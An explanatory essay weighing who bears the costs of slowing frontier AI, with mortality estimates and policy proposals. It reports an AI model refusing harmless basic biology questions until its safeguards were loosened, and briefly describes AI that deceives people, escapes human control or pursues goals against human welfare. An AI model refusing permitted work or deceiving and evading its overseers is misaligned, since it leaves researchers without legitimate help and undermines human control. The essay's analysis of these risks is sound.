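# Who bears the costs of slowing AI and who bears the risks of speeding it

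## The charge, the reply and the question of who decides

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI systems that grow more capable every few months, and people disagree sharply about whether they should slow down. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies build or release more capable AI, and current proposals range from slower improvement to a global ban. Supporters of a slowdown fear that AI developed in haste could kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. Many opponents answer that people would also die because of the delay. Some add that the advocates of caution are wealthy and healthy, while the people it would harm are sick or poor.

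The largest hopes and fears both concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any mind that outperforms people by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player falls far short of this definition because it can do nothing else.

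### The charge

Put as an argument, the charge has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will save many lives and improve many more, through new medicine and faster economic growth.
2. A slowdown would postpone these benefits.
3. The postponement would fall hardest on the sick and the poor, some of whom would die before the benefits arrived.
4. The people who urge a slowdown can afford to wait.

Critics conclude that a slowdown would make the worst-off pay for a precaution that suits the comfortable.

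Marc Andreessen, a billionaire technology investor, made the charge most bluntly in an October 2023 manifesto: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also called deaths "a form of murder" if a blocked AI could have prevented them. Whether delaying a cure amounts to killing is a separate moral question. The charge doesn't depend on the answer, because if people die who would otherwise have lived, that is a cost either way.

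Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, makes the case in more measured terms, arguing that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people now alive because it would hold back medical progress that advanced AI could speed up. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

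The most careful statement is by Bostrom himself, who made his name partly by warning about the dangers of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and these risks add up. The operation carries a large immediate risk of death but, if it goes well, gives the patient many more years in better health. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but only for a limited time. On this view no option is safe, and Bostrom thinks that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

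His daily figure comes to roughly 62 million deaths a year, from all causes worldwide. A one-year slowdown would cause that many deaths only if AI could abolish death almost immediately and everyone could get the treatment at once. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the deaths from delay. The real number depends on how much AI can improve medicine and how quickly the resulting treatments reach patients.

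Bostrom also gives the third premise its best support. He argues that, from narrow self-interest and other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are satisfied and secure. They have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, and the old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer attempt. Bostrom grants that people's actual wishes can differ. For example, an old woman who cares about her grandchild's future may want a slower pace than her own prospects would suggest.

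The same people would die waiting whether or not the fourth premise is true, but it casts doubt on the advocates' right to speak for those who would wait. Whether the advocates are wealthy and healthy is an empirical question, and at least one prominent advocate fits only half the description. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is wealthy. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He accepts the first premise almost in full, expecting AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and still wants a slowdown.

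### The invisible graveyard

The charge draws on an older argument about drug regulation. In 1960 Frances Oldham Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, which European doctors were prescribing for morning sickness. The drug turned out to cause severe deformities in newborns, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Congress then strengthened the FDA and told it to judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi regards that law's consequences as a disaster for public health.

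When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the public sees the victims in photographs and hearings, but when patients die of a disease because a good drug was held up, hardly anyone traces their deaths to the delay. These uncounted dead make up the "invisible graveyard". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* concludes that officials who are blamed for bad drugs but not for late ones will be too cautious. By the same reasoning, the argument goes, slowing AI would also cause deaths that go uncounted, and the people responsible for the slowdown would never have to answer for them.

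The argument identifies a real bias, though it applies imperfectly to AI. A delayed drug usually exists already, and researchers can often estimate how well it works. Sometimes another country already uses it. They can therefore make a decent estimate of how many people died because of the delay. The cures that superintelligence might bring do not exist yet, so any estimate of how many people will die without them is a forecast that depends on other forecasts.

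People who use the phrase tend to leave out a second invisible group, the people a slowdown would save if it prevented a catastrophe. Nobody could point to them, and many of them would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Bostrom lists something close to this among the ways a pause could misfire. If a pause comes too early, it looks pointless, and people become less willing to pause when it would help.

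### The reply

Some defenders of a slowdown dispute the first two premises of the charge. The day after Andreessen's manifesto, a writer for Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, went further on a podcast of the Center for Humane Technology. She argued that current medical progress comes from specialised models, which scientists build on carefully chosen data for one problem at a time, such as reading mammograms or predicting whether a compound is toxic. If Javorsky is right, governments could slow the race to superintelligence and leave most medical AI alone.

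Critics of a pause doubt that anyone can separate the two so neatly. According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, AI that can substitute for human labour would drive nearly all economic growth, so pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880. The comparison is apt if general-purpose systems turn out to do most of the useful work, but much weaker if specialised tools do. Either way, a brief pause would be quite different from forgoing electricity.

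The deeper reply is that delay does lead to deaths, but the four premises omit catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a global scale, with extinction as the extreme case. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sets out the basic argument for taking this risk seriously. It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and developers could do so in the not-too-distant future. Unless they make sure that the machine's goals agree with human values, it may pursue different goals at the expense of human welfare. The machine would not need to be malicious, because almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Häggström considers the timing the most debatable part of the argument, and puts the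 present level of risk well into double-digit percentages.

A catastrophe on that scale would not spare the sick or the poor. It would kill patients waiting for a drug along with the scientists who might have discovered it. Speeding AI could therefore harm the sick and the poor, as slowing it could, but the charge, as usually put, counts only the harm from slowing. Bostrom replies that they still have less to lose, since someone with six months to live risks only six months. That is a serious answer for the dying, but it is much less convincing for a poor child with sixty years ahead of her, whom the phrase "the sick and the poor" groups with them.

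Häggström raises the question of permission with the example of a family in a taxi as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström notes three differences from the release of a powerful AI model. Nobody knows the probability of disaster in the AI case. The potential gains and losses are both far greater, with eight billion lives at risk. And the taxi driver asked the passengers, whereas the head of an AI company has asked almost none of the people whose lives may depend on the decision.

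Häggström thinks all three differences favour restraint. The second is less clear, because a cure for cancer is worth far more than five minutes. If a passenger were having a heart attack, the family's answer might change, which is roughly Bostrom's point. But Bostrom's surgical comparison is weak where Häggström's is strong. A heart patient chooses the operation and bears its risk, whereas a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everybody, including people who are well and people who have said no.

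### Present people and future people

Part of the disagreement is about whose lives to count. People who hold a person-affecting view judge a choice by its effects on those who exist or will exist regardless of the choice, so they give great weight to ordinary deaths from disease. People who hold an impersonal view also count future people whose existence depends on the choice. They give the most weight to extinction, because it would prevent every later generation from being born.

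Häggström gives figures that show how much the expected loss of life depends on whether future people are counted. If a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll among the eight billion people now alive is 8,000 deaths. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people, or ten million billion, might otherwise live on Earth in the future. Including them raises the expected loss to ten billion lives, more than the world's present population. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake, and he does not rest his case on them.

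Bostrom can appear on both sides of the debate largely because he has argued from both views. His 2003 work showed that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays in technology can be the best course if they lower the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, leaves the impersonal one for later, and mostly favours short waits. Barnett rejects the impersonal calculations outright, arguing that they make everyone now alive count for almost nothing.

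The case for caution can rest on living people alone, so the dispute is not only between living patients and hypothetical descendants. Häggström calls the appeal to future generations an impractical detour, because there is little reason to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill the reader and the reader's family within a few years. Whether that case succeeds depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a slowdown would remove.

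### Who may make the trade

In *Optimal Timing*, Bostrom asks when a launch would be best for people, and he says plainly that his results do not by themselves imply a policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper contains "not a word about consent" and finds the omission shockingly elitist. The tone is harsh, but the gap is real. Even if all the numbers were settled, a finding that a gamble is good for people would not authorise anyone to take it for them.

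The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent of sorts. Before it, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility, judged it very unlikely, and wrote that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead. They were right, but a small group had accepted the remaining risk on behalf of everyone else.

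Häggström concedes that if each person held a veto, as a patient does over an operation, no project that affects many people could proceed. He asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. The same consent could be demanded for a slowdown, since patients who would die during it have not agreed to wait, but Häggström does not pursue this.

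It is also not obvious that the companies should set the pace, even a slower one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a question of standing, meaning the rightful authority to make a decision for those it affects, or to be heard in it. Both a laboratory that races ahead and a government that orders a halt need standing.

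Anyone judging a particular proposal can take these matters in order:

1. Define what the proposal would slow, for how long and compared with what.
2. Estimate what the delay would cost the sick and the old.
3. Ask whether the global poor would lose too, given how long new technology takes to reach them.
4. Identify whom faster development would endanger, and how.
5. Weigh the losses from delay against the reduction in risk, group by group, for people alive today.
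6. Test the result for fairness, since both courses impose something on people who have not agreed to it.
7. Check who actually wants AI slower and who wants it faster, instead of assuming it from their income or health.
8. Decide who has the standing to choose.

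## What would be slowed, for how long and compared with what

"Slowing AI" can mean testing one chatbot for an extra month or banning a whole line of research for generations. A cancer patient would lose almost nothing from the first but might lose a great deal from the second. Nobody can say who would lose from a slowdown until its supporters specify what they would slow, for how long and who would act. The losses also depend on what would have happened without the slowdown.

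### What to slow

A company trains a frontier model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. It then tests the model and releases it to customers. Increasingly, it also uses the finished model to help design the next one. A slowdown can apply to any of these stages, and the choice of stage affects who has to wait.

Limits on training usually cap computing power, since officials can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. A 2023 proposal would have banned any model trained with more computing power than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, while allowing smaller models and new uses of existing ones. Everyone would have kept the tools they had but gone without whatever came next. That loss would have grown every year, because all of today's leading models took more computing power to train than GPT-4 did.

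A limit on release keeps doctors and patients from using a finished model, though the company may still use it to build a successor. The limit guards against customers who would misuse the model, for example to design a weapon, but does much less about a model that escapes human control before release. If that is the greater danger, the public has to wait for the model and still faces most of the risk.

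A rule could also restrict the use of AI in AI research. When AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build better ones still, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate of its effect that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made in a report commissioned by Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's scores on standard tests had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with writing code.

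If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of that increase, banning the assistance might cut the pace to 1.2. Progress that now takes a year would then take 20 months, though Anthropic would still move faster than it used to. The estimate is uncertain, as METR stressed, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

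A slowdown of all AI would be much broader than the other limits, because it would also affect the specialised tools that hospitals already use to read scans. Patients would lose something they have today, whereas the other limits would mostly delay benefits they might get later.

### How long, by whom and compared with what

A pause in AI development can delay a benefit by more or less time than the pause itself lasts. To use invented dates, suppose that AI would lead to a new treatment in 2034 without intervention, and that governments stop the training of frontier models for two years from 2027. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, companies might catch up quickly and the treatment might arrive in 2035. If investors leave the field, it might not arrive until 2042. If the treatment was going to come from a specialised model that the pause didn't cover, it would still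 arrive in 2034. Anyone who multiplies the length of a pause by the number of people who die each year is assuming, without showing it, that the delay would be as long as the pause.

The delay also depends on who slows down. If one company stops, its rivals will probably release similar models soon, so patients lose little and the world gains little safety. A slowdown that covers more companies and countries could protect people more, but patients could also lose more. This is why the 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, want international action. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

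Some executives doubt that anyone needs to impose a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who argues that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia thinks market forces are enough. If they are right, companies would slow down on their own whenever safety required it, and an imposed slowdown would add costs while preventing few disasters. But a company's incentive to avoid harming its customers is weaker than the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

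A slowdown should be compared with the path AI would otherwise take, not with its past speed. Amodei believes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, and says that progress would still seem fast under his plan. Patients might then get new treatments sooner than anyone expected in 2024 but later than they would have without the slowdown, and that delay would be a real harm even if nobody noticed it.

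### Four proposals

The employees' statement dates from July 2026, and Amodei's plan from September. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, proposing a treaty that would ban the development of advanced AI.

| Proposal | What it would slow | For how long | Who would act |
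|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet; signers want tools for pacing automated AI research | No period given | The US government, in support of an international effort |
| Amodei's plan | Improvement of frontier models | Long enough to gain perhaps "an extra year or two" | Companies, then democracies, then other governments |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Until approval | A new regulator in the US Commerce Department |
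| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms | No time limit | Governments worldwide |

The July statement does not by itself harm patients. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the signers do not call on anyone to pause or slow down now. They want the option to exist if AI research starts to outrun human control. Any harm from delay would arise only if somebody later used that option, so critics who accuse the signers of making the sick wait are objecting to a decision that nobody has yet made.

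Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, but he says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His first step is to place outside evaluators inside each company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this step, which would slow development only to the extent that the checks take time or uncover problems. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would help because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. In the third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be hard to verify.

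How much a delay improves safety depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. If he is right, a year's delay now would reduce the risk by more than a year's delay in 2023 would have, while patients would make roughly the same sort of sacrifice.

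A requirement for approval before release sets no fixed delay. A safe model might be held back for a few weeks, while a dangerous one might never be released. Amodei proposed a similar requirement in June 2026. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, under his proposal, independent assessors would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block a model, or withdraw it after release, if the assessors found an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that could speed up the other three. In support, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he regarded as proof that AI now matters to national security.

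Such a rule would do harm mostly when a regulator mistakenly holds up a model that would have done more good than harm. Critics of drug regulation have the same worry about the FDA. The draft SAFE AI Act would go beyond approval and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of these bills has become law.

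The charge against slowdowns is strongest against the treaty. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. People who are now old or gravely ill would die before such a delay ended. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly kill everyone, so the delay would not deprive these people of a cure they would otherwise have received. Their proposal therefore depends on a very high estimate of the risk, unlike Amodei's.

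### Sparing medicine

An obvious compromise is to slow dangerous kinds of AI while sparing or even favouring medical ones. Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, proposes shifting the industry's efforts from self-improvement to curing cancer. This appeals because it separates the medical work people most want from the work that most frightens them. It would also suit Javorsky, who credits specialised models with medical progress.

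Specialised medical models would be easy to exempt from a slowdown. Software that only reads mammograms can't take over a computer network, and a cap on computing power wouldn't affect most such software. General-purpose models are harder to exempt, because a model that can read the whole scientific literature, write code and plan experiments on tumours can probably do the same for other purposes, including AI research and the design of pathogens. An exemption for training such a model "for medicine" would cover much of what worries supporters of a slowdown, but without one, patients would lose whatever general models can contribute.

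A company can try to avoid this dilemma by building the general model and blocking its dangerous uses. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, but the first results were discouraging. The next day, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, meaning harmless requests blocked by mistake. The company still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

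An 85% cut suggests that most of the blocked requests had been harmless, unless Anthropic also became willing to accept more risk. Either way, biologists had to work with the stricter version for about two months. Cancer researchers were probably among them, since their work involves a lot of basic biology. The remaining restrictions could also affect them, because viruses cause some cancers and drug developers must test a new medicine's toxicity before giving it to patients.

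The harm may have been modest. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so some users got a worse answer rather than none. The company also corrected much of the problem within weeks, faster than a legislature would usually amend a law. Still, it drew the line in the wrong place at first, even though it had a strong commercial reason to keep its customers happy. A regulator who writes a medical exemption should expect to make similar mistakes, exempting too much or too little.

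### How a pause can misfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm apart from the delay itself. In some, the pause fails to stop the work. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or a government might sign an agreement and cheat. If the rules made an exception for national security, AI work could shift from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Patients would fare especially badly under rules that delayed useful applications and did nothing about the real dangers.

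A pause could also create what Bostrom calls an overhang. If governments stopped the training of new models for three years while the computing power a given budget buys doubled every year, the first model after the pause could use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. Society would face all at once the changes that would otherwise have come in three steps, with no chance to learn from the models in between. Better algorithms would make the jump larger.

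Enforcing a pause might also require surveillance and controls that push the world towards totalitarian government, and a pause meant to be temporary might become a permanent ban.

The list is useful, but its items don't all apply to the same proposal, and some of them conflict. If the work continues elsewhere, a pause delays benefits to patients less than its critics fear, but it also brings less safety. A critic can't fully count both the harm of work continuing elsewhere and the harm of a permanent worldwide ban, since such a ban would evidently mean the work had not continued elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would cover computing infrastructure and research into algorithms, which should limit the overhang, but it would need the most intrusive enforcement. Because training continues under Amodei's plan, it needs much less enforcement and leaves less room for an overhang. Bostrom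 grants that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

Writers on the forum LessWrong disagree about the possibility of a permanent ban. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little, though she admits she may be missing something about the fear of never restarting.

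Three weeks later, the pseudonymous user wolajacy (2026) gave a reason for that fear in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The post argues that AI's rapid progress depends on huge investment, which depends on momentum. A pause would probably scare investors away and bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Progress would then come only from gradual improvements in computer chips, and restarting would be hard.

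AI went through such winters in the 1970s and again around 1990 and recovered from both, which supports Grace's view that a slump would not be permanent. But the recoveries took years, and a fifteen-year slump would outlast most people who are now eighty. Her reply is therefore a strong defence of humanity's long-term prospects but a weaker answer to the old and the sick, who need AI to recover within their lifetimes. Her claim about the stakes also assumes a substantial risk of catastrophe, which many opponents of a slowdown dispute.

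### Two imaginary worlds

The most damaging error in this debate is to compare the real hazards of one course with an ideal version of the other. Supporters of a slowdown make this error when they compare the risk of superintelligence with a world that has no risk at all. During a slowdown, people would still die of disease, and Bostrom points out that other technologies would still threaten everyone. Much of the danger from AI might also remain. If a slowdown lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, its benefit would be two percentage points, not ten.

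Opponents of a slowdown make the same error in reverse when they compare the deaths during it with a world that fast AI has freed from disease. A race might cause a catastrophe before it produces many cures. Even without a catastrophe, getting the same AI a year sooner might save only one million of the 62 million people who die in a year. In that case, a year's delay would lead to one million more deaths.

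Arguments also go wrong when people switch proposals partway through. A critic may attack Amodei's extra year or two as if it were a permanent ban, and a supporter may claim that a few outside evaluators would give protection that only a worldwide halt could. Supporters of medical exemptions may make a subtler version of this mistake if they promise that patients will keep every useful system and the public will be rid of every dangerous one, without considering how many systems are both useful and dangerous.

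## What delay costs the sick and the old

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only an upper limit on how many deaths a day's delay could cause, since it includes murders, car crashes and deaths from malaria that a cheap drug would have prevented. The harm from delay is what people lose because a benefit of AI reaches them later. Estimating it requires knowing what people die of, how many of those deaths AI could prevent, and how soon.

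### Who dies, and of what

Two estimates of worldwide deaths agree closely. The World Health Organization puts deaths in 2023 at 61 million, or about 167,000 a day. *All countries*, a table that INED, France's institute for population studies, draws from UN figures, gives a world population of 8.3 billion and 7.7 deaths a year per 1,000 people, or about 175,000 deaths a day.

The causes are less certain. According to the WHO, governments reported a cause for only about a third of the deaths in 2023. For the rest, researchers rely on statistical models and on interviews with relatives about the dead person's symptoms. The shares below come from Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, which uses a total of 60 million deaths that year.

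| Cause | Share of deaths | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, including stroke | 32% | 53,000 |
| Cancer | 18% | 30,000 |
| Other chronic diseases | 25% | 41,000 |
| Infections | 14% | 23,000 |
| Childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition | 4% | 6,000 |
| Accidents, violence and other causes | 7% | 12,000 |

Chronic diseases cause three-quarters of all deaths. They mostly kill older people, and better science could probably do more about them than about any other cause of death in the table. Infections and problems around birth kill most of the young children who die. Our World in Data points out that vaccines, basic drugs, rehydration and newborn care could already prevent a large share of those deaths. AI might help deliver that care, but preventing those deaths with it doesn't require new discoveries.

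The Global Burden of Disease study estimates in *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* that 4.67 million children under five and 872,000 aged five to fourteen died in 2023, together about 9% of all deaths. Roughly half of those who died were 70 or older, and that share is rising. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, people aged 80 or over accounted for 17% of deaths in 1995 and will account for more than half by the late 2050s.

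These averages combine regions that differ widely. In high-income countries, the average age at death in 2023 was about 81 for women and 75 for men. In sub-Saharan Africa it was 38 and 36, partly because the population is young. *How Am I Going To Die?* (Chamie, 2026) lists malaria, chest infections, diarrhoeal diseases and tuberculosis as the leading causes of death in Nigeria. The phrase "the sick and the old" therefore leaves out many of the people who die in Nigeria, though it describes most of those who die in France.

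### From deaths to delay cost

A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

> lives lost = deaths per year × share that AI would prevent × share of those people who would get the treatment × years of delay

The last number is the delay before patients get the treatment, which can be shorter or longer than the slowdown itself. Here are two invented cases for a slowdown of one year:

| Input | Low case | High case |
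|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 61 million | 61 million |
| Share that AI would prevent | 5% | 60% |
| Share who would get the treatment | 30% | 70% |
| Years of delay | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Lives lost** | **about 460,000** | **about 51 million** |

In the low case, AI leads to treatments that would prevent one in ten deaths from heart disease and cancer if every patient got them. Those diseases cause half of all deaths, so the treatments would prevent 5% of deaths overall. But fewer than a third of patients get them, and AI companies make up half of the lost time once the slowdown ends.

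In the high case, AI prevents four-fifths of deaths from chronic disease, or 60% of all deaths, and the slowdown drives away so many investors that the cures come two years late. The 70% is a loose guess based on the WHO's index of access to essential health services, which was 71 in 2023, according to UNB's *World Health Statistics 2026*. The index is a score, not the percentage of people who get care. New drugs tend to spread more slowly than basic services, so 70% is generous.

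The high figure is more than a hundred times the low one, although both start from the same number of deaths and the same slowdown. Any single figure for deaths from delay therefore depends on the values chosen for the other inputs. Even the low figure is more than the number of young children who die of malaria in a year.

If new treatments spread gradually, the loss from a delay is spread over more years, but it is no smaller than the formula gives. Suppose that AI medicine would save one million people in its first year, two million in its second, and so on up to ten million in its tenth year and every year after that. If everything happens a year later, it saves one million fewer people in each of the first ten years. The total loss is ten million, the same as if the treatments had reached everyone at once, a year late. The loss shrinks only if the delayed treatments catch up, or if ordinary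 medicine would have saved some of those people anyway. Ordinary medicine has been making progress. Death rates from heart disease and stroke have fallen since 1990, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*.

A count of lives also leaves out how much longer each person would have lived. According to Chamie, the average 65-year-old can now expect another 18 years. Global Issues' *Living Longer at Age 80* (2026) reports that an 80-year-old can expect another 10 to 12 years in Japan or France, but only about five in Nigeria, Niger or Mali. A cure for one disease usually gives an old person less extra time than a young person, because someone cured of cancer at 80 may soon die of heart failure.

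Old people would lose far more from delay if AI could reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, an 80-year-old who just misses the treatment loses almost as many years of life as a child who misses it. Nobody knows whether such a treatment is possible, but the largest estimates of the harm from delay assume that it is.

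The last years of an ordinary life have substantial value. Bostrom cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for the patients expected them to give up more.

### How much AI could prevent

The most uncertain input is the share of deaths that AI could prevent. *The Costs of Caution*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Kelsey Piper, gives an optimistic account of it. GPT-4 was new at the time, and many people were calling for a moratorium on more powerful systems. A man had objected on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses did not have time to wait out a moratorium, and Piper thought the objection deserved full consideration.

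Piper argued that AI could bring cures sooner by adding to the supply of researchers. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical scientists, and many useful problems have nobody working on them. If AI could do everything these scientists do, the world might have the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI.

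Piper nonetheless wanted AI to slow down. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI might have been their best chance of living more than a few more years, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. The essay is an early example of a slowdown supporter admitting that people would die because of the delay, possibly including the supporter's own relatives.

The harm of getting AI later is different from the harm of never getting it. If AI brings a cure forward from 2200 to 2040, a two-year slowdown moves it to 2042. The people who die in those two years, possibly millions, lose their chance of a cure. But the slowdown gives up two years of a 160-year gain, and only a permanent ban would give up all of it.

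Emilia Javorsky doubts that more intelligence would speed up medicine nearly as much as Piper supposed. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, she argued that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments approved has hardly grown. Biology has few of the known laws that let physicists work out a great deal, so researchers have to run experiments. Cancer is especially difficult because it evolves and can differ from one part of a tumour to another.

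The 73-day figure is weak evidence, because the number of new papers doesn't measure how well we understand disease. An AI that could read all of them and tell which were sound might be useful, because no human can do that. Javorsky's point about experiments is much stronger, because even a very clever scientist needs five years to find out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years.

She also objects to the cost. Companies will spend more than $540 billion in 2026 on the race to superintelligence, she said, while the US National Cancer Institute spends $7.2 billion a year. This is a good reason to spend more on cancer research, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would help cancer patients, because investors who stopped paying for data centres might not fund that research instead.

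### Who would miss the cure

Suppose a cure would become available in *T* years, and a slowdown would add *D* years. People who would have died before *T* die either way, and people who would live past *T* + *D* get the cure either way. The slowdown costs the lives of those who would die in between. A person's chance of being among them is the chance of being alive at *T* minus the chance of being alive at *T* + *D*. With a constant yearly death rate *m*, that is

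> *e*<sup>−*mT*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*m*(*T*+*D*)</sup>

If a cure is ten years away, a one-year slowdown would push it to eleven. A patient whose disease kills half of those still alive every two years has a 3.1% chance of surviving ten years and a 2.2% chance of surviving eleven. The slowdown therefore lowers this patient's chance of living until the cure by about 0.9 percentage points. It lowers that chance by 2.6 points for a 75-year-old with a 4% yearly risk of death, and by 0.1 points for a 30-year-old with a 0.1% yearly risk.

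These numbers change a great deal if the cure is closer:

| Chance of rescue lost to a one-year delay | Cure in 10 years | Cure in 5 years | Cure in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with two-year median survival | 0.9% | 5.2% | 21% |
| 75-year-old | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 30-year-old | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

People who object to a slowdown usually point to someone who is dying now. If a cure is a year away, this objection holds, because a one-year delay would lower that patient's chance of survival by about 20 percentage points. But if the cure is more than about six and a half years away, the 75-year-old loses more from the delay than the patient does, because the patient will almost certainly have died by then with or without it. Amodei thinks that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, counted from the arrival of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses"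 in a data centre. Even if such AI existed today, a one-year delay to a cure five to ten years away would lower the patient's chance of survival by only about 1 to 5 percentage points. If such AI is still years away, the patient would lose less.

The constant death rate, which Bostrom's basic model also uses, simplifies the arithmetic but understates what old people lose. In France in 2021, one in 106 people aged 65 and about one in 29 aged 80 died, according to Our World in Data's *Death rates have declined across all ages*, so the risk doubles roughly every eight years of age. If the 75-year-old's risk starts at 4% and rises at that rate, the loss from a one-year delay to a cure ten years away is about 5%, not 2.6%. A typical French 75-year-old starts with a risk nearer 2% and loses about 4%.

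The example may understate the gravely ill patient's loss as well, since some patients live much longer than their doctors expect. But it assumes the cure would still work on someone with advanced disease, and many treatments work best early.

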